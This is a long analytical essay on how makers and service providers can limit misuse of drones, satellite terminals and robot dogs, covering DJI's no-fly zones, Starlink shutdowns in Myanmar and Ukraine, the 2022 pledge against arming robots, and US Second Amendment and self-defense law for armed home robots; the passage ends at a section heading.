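Once a buyer has a drone, export officials and shops can do little, but the maker can still limit it through its software or a service it needs, such as a satellite connection. DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, relied mostly on software in the drone, and in 2024 and 2025 it replaced its strictest limit with a warning that pilots can dismiss. SpaceX, which runs the satellite internet network Starlink, has remotely cut off thousands of terminals. Cutting off Russian troops disrupted their army, while DJI's no-fly zones do not seem to have ever disrupted one. But Ukraine later found that a limit similar to SpaceX's could hamper its own drones.

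### What DJI's safeguards do

DJI introduced geofences in 2013. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas, such as airports, prisons and government buildings. If it came close to one, it warned the pilot through the app and would not enter (Fortune, 2015). A block like this stops people who don't know the rules, or who would break them only if it were easy. It has no effect outside the mapped areas, which are unlikely to include the Guerrero villages that cartels bomb.

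The buyer of a new DJI drone must also activate it by connecting it to the internet and signing in to an account. In 2017 DJI announced that a drone that hadn't been activated would fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up, with no live video. Activation gives the company a record linking the drone to an account. But an account doesn't prove who the buyer is, and someone can activate a drone in one country and resell it in another.

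Remote ID is a radio signal in which a flying drone broadcasts its identity, its position and usually its pilot's position. American rules have required it since 2023 on most drones that owners must register. Police can use the signal to find a careless pilot near an airport, but it doesn't prevent any flight. In a war it could lead the enemy to the pilot, so fighters have a strong reason to avoid it. A home-built drone doesn't broadcast Remote ID unless its builder adds the equipment.

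In April 2022 DJI also suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine to help keep its drones out of combat, but both armies continued to fly them. Such a suspension blocks only purchases from the company or its official dealers.

A month before the suspension, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had asked DJI to block the drones Russian troops were using. DJI replied that it could geofence all of Ukraine, but that this would affect every DJI drone there. Ukrainian soldiers depended on the same models, so the offer was of little use to them.

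### From no-fly zones to warnings

DJI began turning its no-fly zones into warnings in January 2024, in Britain and several European Union countries, including Germany and France. It made the same change in the United States on January 13, 2025, and planned to extend it to the remaining EU countries that month. DJI (2025) announced that the American version replaced the company's own map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Areas that had been off limits became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot, who decides whether to fly on.

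DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade none of them had made geofencing compulsory. They had chosen Remote ID instead, which DJI compares to a license plate. The old map also differed from official American data around some airports. Pilots with instant official clearance to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request, which was a problem for police and rescue teams that sometimes had to fly immediately.

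The complaint about delays is convincing, but it could also justify exempting only rescue services from the block. DJI's claim that the system was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool" is harder to accept, because stopping a drone from entering an airport's airspace without an unlocking license from its maker is enforcement, whatever the company intended.

The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) objected that pilots can bypass the warnings, and cited a recent collision between an unauthorized DJI drone and a firefighting plane. That collision, over the Los Angeles fires, happened on January 9, four days before DJI made the change in the United States, so the change can't have caused it, and the old system evidently didn't prevent it. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* noted that anyone can walk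 into an American electronics store and buy a model that Ukraine uses as a bomber. Hunterbrook has links to an investment firm, which is a reason for some caution, but the point is correct, and it supports checking buyers more than restoring the no-fly map.

DJI does not appear to have reversed the change in 2026. Determined users can defeat the limits that remain, as DJI warned in October (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*).

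Governments are now considering their own requirements. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (February 2026) promised a package of proposals by the third quarter of that year. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the package would extend registration and Remote ID to drones above 100 grams and prevent a drone from taking off until someone entered an operator's number. The value of requiring a number would depend on whether anything checks that it is real and belongs to the person flying.

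The United States may remove DJI's products from shops altogether. TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* reports that the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment for sale, has proposed withdrawing DJI drones it had already approved. The US government's main concern is that China could obtain data from the drones. A sales ban might make it harder for a cartel to buy DJI drones in Texas, but it would not affect shops in Mexico.

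### Did geofences reduce misuse?

No independent study of this seems to exist. DJI states that the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it has an interest in that conclusion and gave no figures. The statement also covers roughly a year of ordinary flying in Europe, so it doesn't show what armed groups do.

In 2017, users noticed that DJI had marked large parts of Iraq and Syria as closed to flights on its map. Islamic State was using the company's quadcopters there to drop explosives, which makes this the closest thing to a test of geofencing against an armed group. The group's drone attacks fell later that year, but it was also losing Mosul and most of its other territory, along with its workshops and pilots. The geofence may have contributed to the fall in attacks, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the military defeat.

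In Mexico, however, cartels learned to bomb villages while hard no-fly zones were still DJI's standard policy. At the webinar that Small Wars Journal summarized, NCITE's Austin Doctor said that cartels can get drones through fairly normal retail channels, with fewer restrictions than on firearms. He cited the tens of thousands of drone flights that US authorities tracked near the border in 2025. Geofences probably prevented some accidental flights near airports, as DJI intended, but their removal is unlikely to have made much difference to cartels or militias.

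### Shutting off scam compounds in Myanmar

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that connects to the internet through SpaceX's satellites. It works only if SpaceX's network accepts it, so the company can remotely cut off a terminal it sold years ago. One large shutdown involved fraud rather than drones, but it shows how well a company can cut off a criminal group.

Criminal organizations run compounds in Myanmar, near the Thai border, where workers, some of them trafficked, defraud people around the world. Many compounds got their internet from Thailand until February 2025, when Thailand cut the connections to five areas and the compounds began to rely more on Starlink. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organization, counted 2,492 Starlink connections at eight major compounds in April 2025, more than twice as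 many as a year earlier. Before February, Starlink had too little traffic to rank among Myanmar's internet providers, but it ranked first every day from July 3 to October 1, according to Tuoi Tre News.

In October 2025 Myanmar's military raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and seized 30 terminals. Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice-president, then announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'". The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that it was unclear when the company disabled them. It may have disabled some or all of them before the raid.

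SpaceX's figure is close to the number of connections counted in April, but Starlink use kept growing after that, and the two figures may not cover the same places. SpaceX reportedly missed some terminals at KK Park and another compound. In November the US Department of Justice obtained warrants to seize more terminals and indicated that SpaceX should disable them. PBS reported that the fraud continued, although the military spent weeks demolishing buildings. The shutdown may have hurt the gangs, but it happened in the same weeks as the raids, so its separate effect is unknown.

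It is also unclear how many lawful users lost their connection. According to figures cited by the Stimson Center, 80 of Myanmar's 330 cities have no conventional internet access. Doctors, journalists and aid workers there depend on satellite internet. SpaceX described the terminals it disabled by their location, so a clinic or shop next to a compound could have lost service too. The company does not appear to have published a list of locations or a count of terminals disabled by mistake.

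### Ukraine's list of approved terminals

In Ukraine, SpaceX faced the problem DJI had faced in 2022, with both sides using its product in the same area. Russian troops were using Starlink at fixed positions by the end of 2023. According to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026), they began steering drones with it on a large scale in December 2025, as Ukraine had done for years. Satellite links are difficult to jam and let a pilot steer a drone from far away. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that these links extended the range of Russian FPV drones and put more of Ukraine's supply lines at risk. On January 26, 2026, a Russian drone with a Starlink link circled over Kyiv for several hours.

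A week later Ukraine's cabinet approved a "whitelist" of terminals, which RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) describes as a response to those drones. The government decides which terminals are listed, and SpaceX's network rejects all others in the country. Civilians can register a terminal in one free visit to a service center, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*. Businesses and the military register through their own channels.

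The Institute for the Study of War dates the block on Russian users to February 1, while OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, says SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on February 5. Ukraine also introduced speed limits to stop terminals from working on fast-moving drones, and these may have come first.

OSW found that the Starlink cut-off had damaged Russian communications, but it also recorded Russian advances in Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk. An adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, who called the result a catastrophe for Russian command, was exaggerating when he or she said that same week that assaults had stopped. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the cut-off was already weakening attacks on Ukrainian supplies. Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, according to The Insider's *No connection*.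 Russia's loss of Starlink probably helped, but an offensive also depends on troops, weather and surprise.

The list also caused problems for Ukrainians it was meant to help. Soldiers often use terminals that they or volunteers bought privately, and units that had not registered them promptly had trouble connecting, according to *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Nobody seems to have published a count of the civilians who lost service. By October it had emerged that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. Ukraine had already changed its rules in July to require two identifying numbers for each terminal, according to UNN's *В Украине обновили верификацию Starlink*.

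Khimich thinks a government must either restrict civilian purchases or accept that enemies will use a network open to everyone. The whitelist is a compromise, since anyone can still buy a terminal but needs permission to use it. A thousand false registrations are a serious failure, but the list still has value. Russia had to recruit someone to get connections it could previously buy, and Ukraine can remove a terminal from the list once it discovers the fraud.

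### When the limit fell on Ukraine

On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian officials said that SpaceX had stopped their military terminals from working above 160 kilometres per hour. These terminals use Starshield, the military version of Starlink. One corps reported that connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour and that its units had canceled missions. Nobody had warned them, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). The cap also affected drones that intercept Russian attack drones and drones that carry supplies to the front.

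No one publicly accepted responsibility for the cap. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the US military and ultimately the president decided such limits, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says SpaceX restricts military Starlink services, disrupting drone missions* (2026). President Trump denied that the White House was involved. Musk later accused Ukraine's military of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using it "for offensive drone strikes to kill people", as quoted in Hearn's *Starlink Lifts Restrictions on Ukraine, President Zelensky Says* (2026). Ukraine disputed this, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). Musk's two explanations are hard to reconcile, because the first attributes the cap to the US government and the second presents it as SpaceX's response to a breach of its terms.

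President Zelensky saw the cap as retaliation for his refusal to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, according to *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026). But Starlink doesn't work inside Russia, and the drones that hit the refineries use other links. If the cap was retaliation, it put pressure on Ukraine by weakening other operations, including its air defense.

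Ukraine's defense ministry announced on October 24 that full speeds had returned. By November 12 the speed limits were back, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). Two days later Zelensky said the limits had dangerous political implications, as The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Zelenskiy escalates criticism of SpaceX over speed caps* (2026) reports. He said they were still in force on November 24 in an interview described in The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*.

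### Who can remove a limit and who can impose one

A limit built into a drone works without a connection and applies equally to every owner, so no executive can turn it against one side in the middle of a war. But owners have the drone in their possession and can take as long as they need to remove the limit, and people who build their own drones avoid it entirely. Device limits are therefore easiest to avoid for the groups most likely to fly armed drones.

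A company that runs a service can restrict chosen users long after the sale. OpenAI used this kind of power when it closed the account of the developer with the motorized rifle. But the company has to know which users to cut off. SpaceX did not know which terminals in Ukraine were Russian until the government gave it a list. Ukraine's arrangement is better than leaving the choice to SpaceX, because an elected government is accountable for who is on the list. In Myanmar, however, the same system would let the military decide whether resistance units, or the clinics and reporters in their areas, could communicate.

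The Stimson Center recommends that satellite companies check their customers' identities, watch for unusual use and report publicly on what they shut down. It also wants governments to strengthen the licensing of satellite providers. A fast appeal after a shutdown would also help, because a clinic that loses its connection by mistake should be able to get it back within a day. Warning users before a shutdown would give a scam compound time to prepare. An army that relies on a service for air defense needs more protection than an appeal, such as a contract that names who can restrict the service and requires notice.

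These powers don't yet apply to most drones in private hands, because a small quadcopter usually communicates directly with its pilot's controller. Satellite companies would gain influence if cartels began steering drones over long distances, which NCITE's researchers expect satellite links to make easier. The companies would have no influence over a robot that needs no connection after launch. A maker could combine the two kinds of limit by designing such a robot to stop working unless it regularly checked in online. But a skilled owner might still remove the check, and a village's drones would stop working whenever its government cut off the internet.

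## The robot makers' 2022 pledge not to arm their machines

In October 2022 six robot makers promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. One of the companies was Unitree, a Chinese firm that dominates the market for robot dogs. Militaries and private owners have since shown several of its models carrying weapons, though there is no public evidence that Unitree armed any of them. The pledge has no penalty and no auditor, so its effect depends on how each company deals with customers who arm its robots. Boston Dynamics, the American company that led the effort, reserves the right to disable a robot whose owner arms it. Unitree seems to do little more than ask customers not to arm its robots.

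### What the companies promised

The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), the first report on the letter. Boston Dynamics, ANYbotics and Unitree make four-legged robots. Agility makes a humanoid, Clearpath makes wheeled robots used largely by researchers, and Open Robotics maintained the Robot Operating System. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, said he was concerned about "makeshift efforts" by individuals to arm robots they had bought.

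The six companies pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. The full text, posted on ANYbotics' website as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, also commits them to reviewing customers' intended uses "when possible" and to exploring technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization. Military Times (2022) cited the phrase "when possible", which lets each company decide when a review is practical, as a reason for skepticism.

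The companies did not define "general-purpose", but the word seems to leave out machines designed as weapons from the start. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the letter in *Robotics industry takes a stand* but noted that the companies could still work with armies and police on other kinds of robots. The pledge binds Boston Dynamics but not its parent company, Hyundai, and Stop Killer Robots pointed out that another Hyundai subsidiary was developing a legged military robot with weapons.

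The signatories added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves. It is unclear whether this covers armed robot dogs, which were hardly established in 2022. The signatories made no similar exception for private self-defense. A developer who had mounted a toy gun on a Unitree robot asked on a robotics forum, in *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, whether a robot dog built to protect a family from intruders would be acceptable. The letter's wording would bar signatories from helping to build an armed one for such a family or for the villagers of Guajes de Ayala.

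The developer also accused Clearpath and Open Robotics of hypocrisy, because US Army programs for robotic combat vehicles rely on the Robot Operating System. This is a fair challenge to the promise not to "support" others in arming robots. Still, publishing general software that an army later adopts is much weaker support than helping it mount a gun on a robot.

Ghost Robotics, the most prominent maker of military robot dogs, did not sign the pledge. The American company had displayed a robot with a rifle on its back at an army trade show in 2021. It has delivered roughly 1,000 Vision 60 robots, most of them to armed forces and government agencies for work such as surveillance and searches, according to a Reuters report by Martina in August 2026. Tesla, which was developing a humanoid robot, did not sign either, as Fortune (2022) noted.

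### Robots that private owners armed

Unitree had lost track of at least one robot before it signed the pledge. In July 2022 a video showed a Unitree robot dog firing a gun that a Russian hoverbike manufacturer, Alexander Atamanov, had reportedly fitted. The next month a robot that looked like Unitree's Go1 appeared at an arms fair in Moscow with a rocket launcher. Unitree's co-founder, Chen Li, responded that all its products were for civilians. The company said it could not trace the robot and blamed resellers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*. Two months later, Unitree promised in the pledge to review its customers' plans.

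The Ohio company Throwflame sells the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back. It is built on Unitree's Go2, and The War Zone's *Meet The Flamethrowing Robodog Named Thermonator* gives its price as $9,420. The headline of heise online's *Thermonator* calls the machine autonomous, but the article describes it as remote-controlled and says the seller intends it for largely peaceful tasks.

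An earlier version of the Thermonator, a robot dog that carries a flamethrower, appears to have used Unitree's Go1. Gizmodo attributed that choice to the strict user agreement for Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog. If that is right, Boston Dynamics' rules kept a flamethrower off Spot, but the builder turned to Unitree, which had signed the same pledge. Unitree does not appear to have responded publicly to the Thermonator or tried to stop its sale.

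### Unitree's robots in military exercises

In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robot, armed with a rifle it could fire, in a joint exercise with Cambodia. Unitree said it did not sell to China's military, and the NZ Herald reported that nobody knew how the army had obtained the robot. In April 2025 the military released a video of a Go2 firing a rifle, with a close-up of Unitree's logo. Three months later a vocational college in Chongqing held a training exercise with two armed Unitree robot dogs, according to the research firm Kharon. Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions.

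US Marines did something similar in the fall of 2023, when they attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 and fired it remotely, according to Martina.

DW found that a widely shared clip of armed Unitree humanoids at a shooting drill was made with artificial intelligence. The footage of the robot dogs is stronger evidence because the Chinese military and state television published it.

In August 2025 Unitree said that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, accepts that Unitree "isn't really lying". He argues that tax breaks, state designations and university purchases bring civilian robots to the Chinese military without any company having to decide to supply it. Under such a system, a company's promise about its own intentions does little to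 keep its robots from the military.

Unitree's record looks worse on its promise to review its customers. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licenses for classified defense research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may not have seen those documents, and a dealer may have made the sale. Still, even a brief review should have raised questions about a university known for weapons research.

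A newer case is harder to explain by resale. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W, a robot dog with wheels, appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia weeks before the company unveiled the model. If the timing is right, someone obtained the robot before its public launch, which suggests closer ties to Unitree than an ordinary buyer would have. But Unitree may have quietly supplied early units to civilian customers, or the armed machine may have been a similar model.

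The US government has since acted against Unitree, though not for breaking the pledge. In June 2026 the Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies, which bars it from Defense Department contracts. *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cited indirect state ownership and government assistance. In July the Federal Communications Commission barred new models of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. Unitree's existing major products remain on sale, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026). The ban applies whether or not a manufacturer keeps weapons off its robots, so it presumably also covers any that ANYbotics makes in Switzerland.

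### New owners, same pledge

No signatory appears to have publicly withdrawn, but several have changed hands or raised money from new investors. Intrinsic, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics in December 2022. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory equipment, bought Clearpath in 2023. Hyundai already controlled Boston Dynamics when the companies signed the pledge. Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. According to Sun, its 364-page prospectus contains no mention of the military.

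Unitree now also advertises robots for security work. In October 2026 it presented a humanoid that, in the demonstration video, shields a person from an attack (Global Times, *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'*, 2026). Selling an unarmed bodyguard robot doesn't break the pledge, but buyers who want protection may be more tempted than factory owners to add a weapon.

### How a maker can enforce its promise

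A maker's most direct tool is the sales contract. The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) voids the warranty and immediately ends the software license of any owner who uses Spot as a weapon or to enable one. The company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions and sue for indirect losses, which the contract otherwise rules out. American police departments must publish a policy on how they will use Spot, which should address weapons.

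Boston Dynamics also screens buyers. It talks with prospective customers about how they plan to use the robot, and in 2021 it told Vice that it checked purchase requests against a US government list of people barred from receiving exports. It has turned down at least one customer whose plan didn't involve a weapon. Michael Perry, a company vice-president, told the Associated Press in 2020 that somebody had wanted Spot for a haunted house "and we said no to that".

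After a sale, the company can refuse to repair a robot or renew its license. Perry said a Spot without a renewed license would eventually deactivate, according to the AP report in the Daily Herald. An expiring license, like a regular online check, could stop a robot that no shutdown command can reach. The license is also non-transferable, so in principle a second-hand buyer needs the company's agreement to use the software, which gives the company more control over resale than most hardware makers have.

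The one well-known test of these powers came before the pledge, in February 2021, when an art collective called MSCHF put a paintball gun on a Spot and let internet users steer it around a gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned the project, and Gizmodo noted that the company could disable the robot remotely. The event went ahead and ended when the robot malfunctioned, according to The Conversation. It's unclear whether Boston Dynamics had any part in the malfunction. The company does not seem to have announced shutting down any armed Spot, so outsiders can't tell whether its threat to do so works or has never been needed.

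Unitree also has sale terms, under which buyers promise not to use its robots for weapons or military purposes and may not modify them without authorization. The stated consequence of a violation is that Unitree accepts no responsibility for any resulting damage, which protects the company more than the people a robot could hurt. In the Go2's manual, Unitree asks users not to make dangerous modifications. There is no public record of the company refusing service to an owner who armed a robot or disabling the robot.

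A company can adopt similar terms without signing anything. UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker outside the pledge, also bans military and terrorist use.

Of the companies' promises, the one to explore technical features has produced the least. No signatory is known to sell a robot that detects an unauthorized weapon. A maker could program a robot to accept only approved attachments, or to stop if its software recognized a gun. Either method would be awkward for researchers, who often build their own equipment for these machines, and would need exceptions, because Boston Dynamics (2024) markets Spot to bomb squads with a partner's tool for disabling suspected bombs.

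### What the pledge is worth

The main argument for the pledge is that companies that have given up arming their own robots are more believable when they ask for a law against others doing so. The signers asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse, and Boston Dynamics went on to support a state ban in Massachusetts. At a 2025 hearing, its lawyer, Kelly Peterson, cited people who mount machine guns on robot dogs and sell flamethrower robots, according to *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025). The pledge also set a public standard for the companies that signed it, and reporters have asked Unitree about armed robot dogs partly because it was one of them.

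The pledge may not have changed how any signatory treats its customers. Boston Dynamics had banned weapons in its contracts about two years earlier. The other signatories have not visibly penalized Unitree for its failures, and its name remains on the letter. Ghost Robotics and other rivals can sell armed robots to anyone the law allows. Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots* compares the problem to Toyota pickups, which irregular forces have turned into fighting vehicles since the 1980s without Toyota's help.

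How well a company can keep the pledge depends at least as much on the price of its robots as on its good faith. Spot costs about $75,000, so Boston Dynamics can interview its buyers. Unitree's Go2 started at $1,600, about the price of a good camera drone, and the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, so it can't interview every buyer. A militia or cartel that wanted a robot dog would almost certainly choose the cheaper one. None of the armed robot dogs described here belonged to such a group, and none is known to have picked its own targets.

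Unitree could still do more at little cost. It could require owners to activate their robots through an account, as DJI does with drones, and refuse to renew software for sellers such as Throwflame. It could also decline university orders that state a weapons purpose. The other five signatories have some leverage over Unitree. Each could publish how many buyers it has refused and how many robots it has disabled. They could ask Unitree to do the same, and remove Unitree's name from the letter if it won't.

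## Home robots and school drones under American self-defense law

The robot makers' pledge has no exception for a family that wants an armed robot to guard its home, but American law might allow one. Two separate bodies of law would apply. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms" and limits which weapons a government can ban. Self-defense law determines whether someone who used a weapon committed a crime or owes the victim money, so an owner with a constitutional right to the robot could still go to prison for firing its weapon.

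No court seems to have ruled on an armed home robot. Cases about handguns, rifles and a shotgun wired to a farmhouse door suggest that a robot has a fair chance of legal protection if its owner fires it by remote control, but very little if it fires by itself. Some American schools have begun installing pepper-spray drones that people fly from a control room in Texas.

### Three imaginary robots

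Szymanski, a US Army lawyer who taught at West Point, asked in *Gunba Control* (2021) whether the Second Amendment would stop a state from banning three armed machines that nobody yet sold. Each has an ordinary 9mm handgun and a camera that sends live video to the owner's phone. The owner has to enter a code and confirm the order for every shot, so none of the three is an autonomous armed robot.

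One example is a drone that patrols the outside of a house. Another is a robot dog that guards property or walks beside its owner in public. The "Gunba" looks like a robot vacuum cleaner and works only inside one home. If someone carries it out of the home, it shuts down and alerts the owner, the manufacturer and the police.

In Szymanski's example, 76-year-old Marion hears an intruder, locks himself in his bedroom and calls the police, who are at least eight minutes away. His Gunba shows him a stranger with a knife. Marion presses the button, and the robot kills the intruder. Szymanski concludes that courts would probably uphold bans on the drone and the dog but strike down a ban on the Gunba.

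### The Supreme Court's tests

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down Washington's ban on keeping handguns at home. The majority held that the Second Amendment protects an individual right to have weapons for lawful purposes, above all self-defense at home, whether or not the owner serves in a militia. The right covers weapons "in common use" among law-abiding people, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones.

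The result for a robot could depend on whether a judge treats the gun or the whole robot as the weapon. Millions of Americans own handguns, so the pistol inside the Gunba is in common use, but nobody owns a Gunba. Szymanski thought a judge could decide either way and relied more on the dangers these machines pose. Outdoors, a stray bullet can hit a neighbor, and a thief can pick up a drone with a flat battery. People who pass a robot dog can't tell whether it is accompanying its owner or aiming at them, whereas a person with a holstered gun usually has to draw it before aiming. Most of these dangers disappear inside a house.

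Szymanski also relied on a balancing test that most federal appeals courts used at the time. Judges weighed the burden on gun owners against the government's reasons and were strictest about laws that reached into the home. The Supreme Court rejected that test a year later in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). If the Second Amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction fits the country's "historical tradition of firearm regulation". In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court used this approach to uphold a law disarming people whom a court has found to be a credible threat to someone else.

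*Bruen* makes Szymanski's conclusions about the drone and the dog less certain. In that case, which concerned handguns carried in public, the Court held that the right to bear arms extends beyond the home. A state also can no longer defend a ban just by showing that armed drones over a neighborhood are a bad idea. It must point to old laws that are similar enough. A 1771 New Jersey law against setting a loaded gun to go off by a string or other contrivance is a good match for machines that fire by themselves, but a much weaker one for the Gunba, which fires only on a person's command.

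### Can a robot be one of the "arms"?

Terzian (2013), in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, argued that robotic weapons were not yet "arms" in the constitutional sense but could become so. He found little basis in *Heller* or the Constitution for some lawyers' view that "bear" limits the Second Amendment to weapons a person can carry. He also proposed a right to employ a bodyguard, human or robot, as an extension of the right to self-defense. A federal appeals court had used similar reasoning to protect firing ranges, because owning a gun is of limited use without practice.

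A robot with a steady aim could also be safer for everyone nearby than a person with a gun. Some people can't handle a gun safely because of arthritis, fear or lack of training, and even trained people miss. Szymanski cites a study of more than 130 shootings by Dallas police, in which officers hit their target 35 percent of the time.

The Supreme Court made the argument about "bear" harder to win in *Bruen*, when it repeated *Heller*'s statement that the Second Amendment covers "bearable arms". A robot that walks by itself does not fit that phrase well. Szymanski expects governments to answer the bodyguard comparison by saying that human guards are licensed and can judge a threat for themselves, while a remote-controlled dog only does what its owner orders. A robot that judged threats for itself would be more like a bodyguard, but it would also be more like the spring guns that New Jersey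 banned.

The simplest objection is that any new weapon is unusual, but that reasoning would let a government ban a weapon early and then defend the ban because few people own one. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, acknowledged this problem as an appeals judge in 2011. In 2024, judges on another appeals court worried about the reverse, that a dangerous weapon could win protection by selling well before lawmakers reacted. Both worries are reasonable, and they give manufacturers and legislators a reason to hurry. Szymanski advised makers that "time may be of the essence".

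In *From Muskets to Machine Guns?* (2026), law student White proposes dropping the common-use test. White argues that the old rule on dangerous and unusual weapons punished people who terrified the public with them and did not ban any type of weapon. On that view, a state could probably punish an owner who sent an armed robot dog down a busy street, but would find it harder to ban armed robot dogs altogether.

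Eric Ruben, a law professor, would take the constitutional right in nearly the opposite direction. Ruben (2020), in *An Unstable Core*, argued that if self-defense is the core of the right, the limits on self-defense, including the preference for avoiding deadly force, should help define the right. Ruben (2021), in *Law of the Gun*, added that "arms" include stun guns and chemical sprays, which many Americans prefer to guns. A home robot with pepper spray might therefore have a better claim to constitutional protection than the Gunba. But a year before the Court adopted a historical test, Ruben also warned that a purely historical one would work badly for such weapons, because no old laws limited the strength of a spray.

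A pending Supreme Court case could clarify some of this. On June 30, 2026, the justices agreed to decide whether the Constitution guarantees a right to own AR-15-type rifles (US Supreme Court, *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL*, 2026). They will hear the case together with one from Connecticut in the fall, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court agrees to hear challenges to assault weapons bans* (2026). Lower courts disagree. In July a federal appeals court struck down New Jersey's limits on such rifles, while another court upheld Illinois's, according to a list of cases kept by Everytown Law, which supports gun regulation. A ruling based on how many people own AR-15s would have little bearing on a type of robot that nobody owns, while a clear definition of "dangerous and unusual" would matter much more.

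### When an owner may fire

Even a weapon the Constitution protects may be fired only within the usual limits of necessity and proportionality. The defender must reasonably believe that force is necessary, and may use deadly force only against a threat of death or serious injury. Many states give people more leeway at home by not requiring them to retreat, and some also presume that a person who breaks into an occupied house is dangerous.

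Marion would probably have a good defense in most states, because a stranger with a knife has broken into the house where he is hiding. But the Gunba has a speaker and can fire non-lethal rounds. A prosecutor could ask why Marion did not warn the intruder first, when a locked door and a robot stood between them. Each alternative a machine gives its owner makes it harder to show that a deadly shot was necessary.

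Whether a shot is lawful depends more on who is in danger than on where the owner is. Szymanski suggests that a parent working late could use the Gunba to protect sleeping children, which could be lawful. If the children are staying with their grandparents that night, the same shot protects only property and is probably a crime.

Video may not prevent tragic mistakes. Szymanski cites a count of at least 47 Americans who, between 2015 and 2018, shot friends, relatives, roommates or emergency workers they mistook for intruders. Just over half of the cases led to criminal charges.

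### The shotgun in the farmhouse

The best-known American case on unattended weapons began in an empty Iowa farmhouse. Trespassers had been getting in for ten years, despite boarded windows and warning signs. The owners, the Brineys, wired a 20-gauge shotgun to a doorknob so that opening the door would fire it. They put up no sign about the gun. Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the shot badly injured his leg.

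Katko was fined $50 for his part in the break-in, but he sued the Brineys and a jury awarded him $30,000. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). It held that nobody may protect property with force likely to kill or seriously injure unless the intruder also threatens someone's safety.

The court may have left room for some deadly devices. Under a rule then common in civil cases, a trap's owner was not liable if the intruder turned out to be someone the owner could lawfully have shot in person. Szymanski reads *Katko* as allowing deadly devices where the ordinary rules of self-defense would allow the force.

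The Supreme Court of California closed that opening for criminal cases in its state in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). After a theft, Don Ceballos had rigged a pistol to fire when his garage doors opened. While he was out, an unarmed 16-year-old forced the lock and was shot in the face. The court upheld Ceballos's conviction for assault with a deadly weapon. It reasoned that a person who is present may realize that deadly force isn't needed, while a device "without mercy or discretion" can just as easily hit a child, firefighter or police officer. It also objected that the older rule made guilt depend on who happened to open the door.

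Iowa's legislature went further, and the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or trap that a person is meant to trigger and that can cause serious injury. The section has no exception for burglars or for traps in an occupied home.

### If the machine can recognize people

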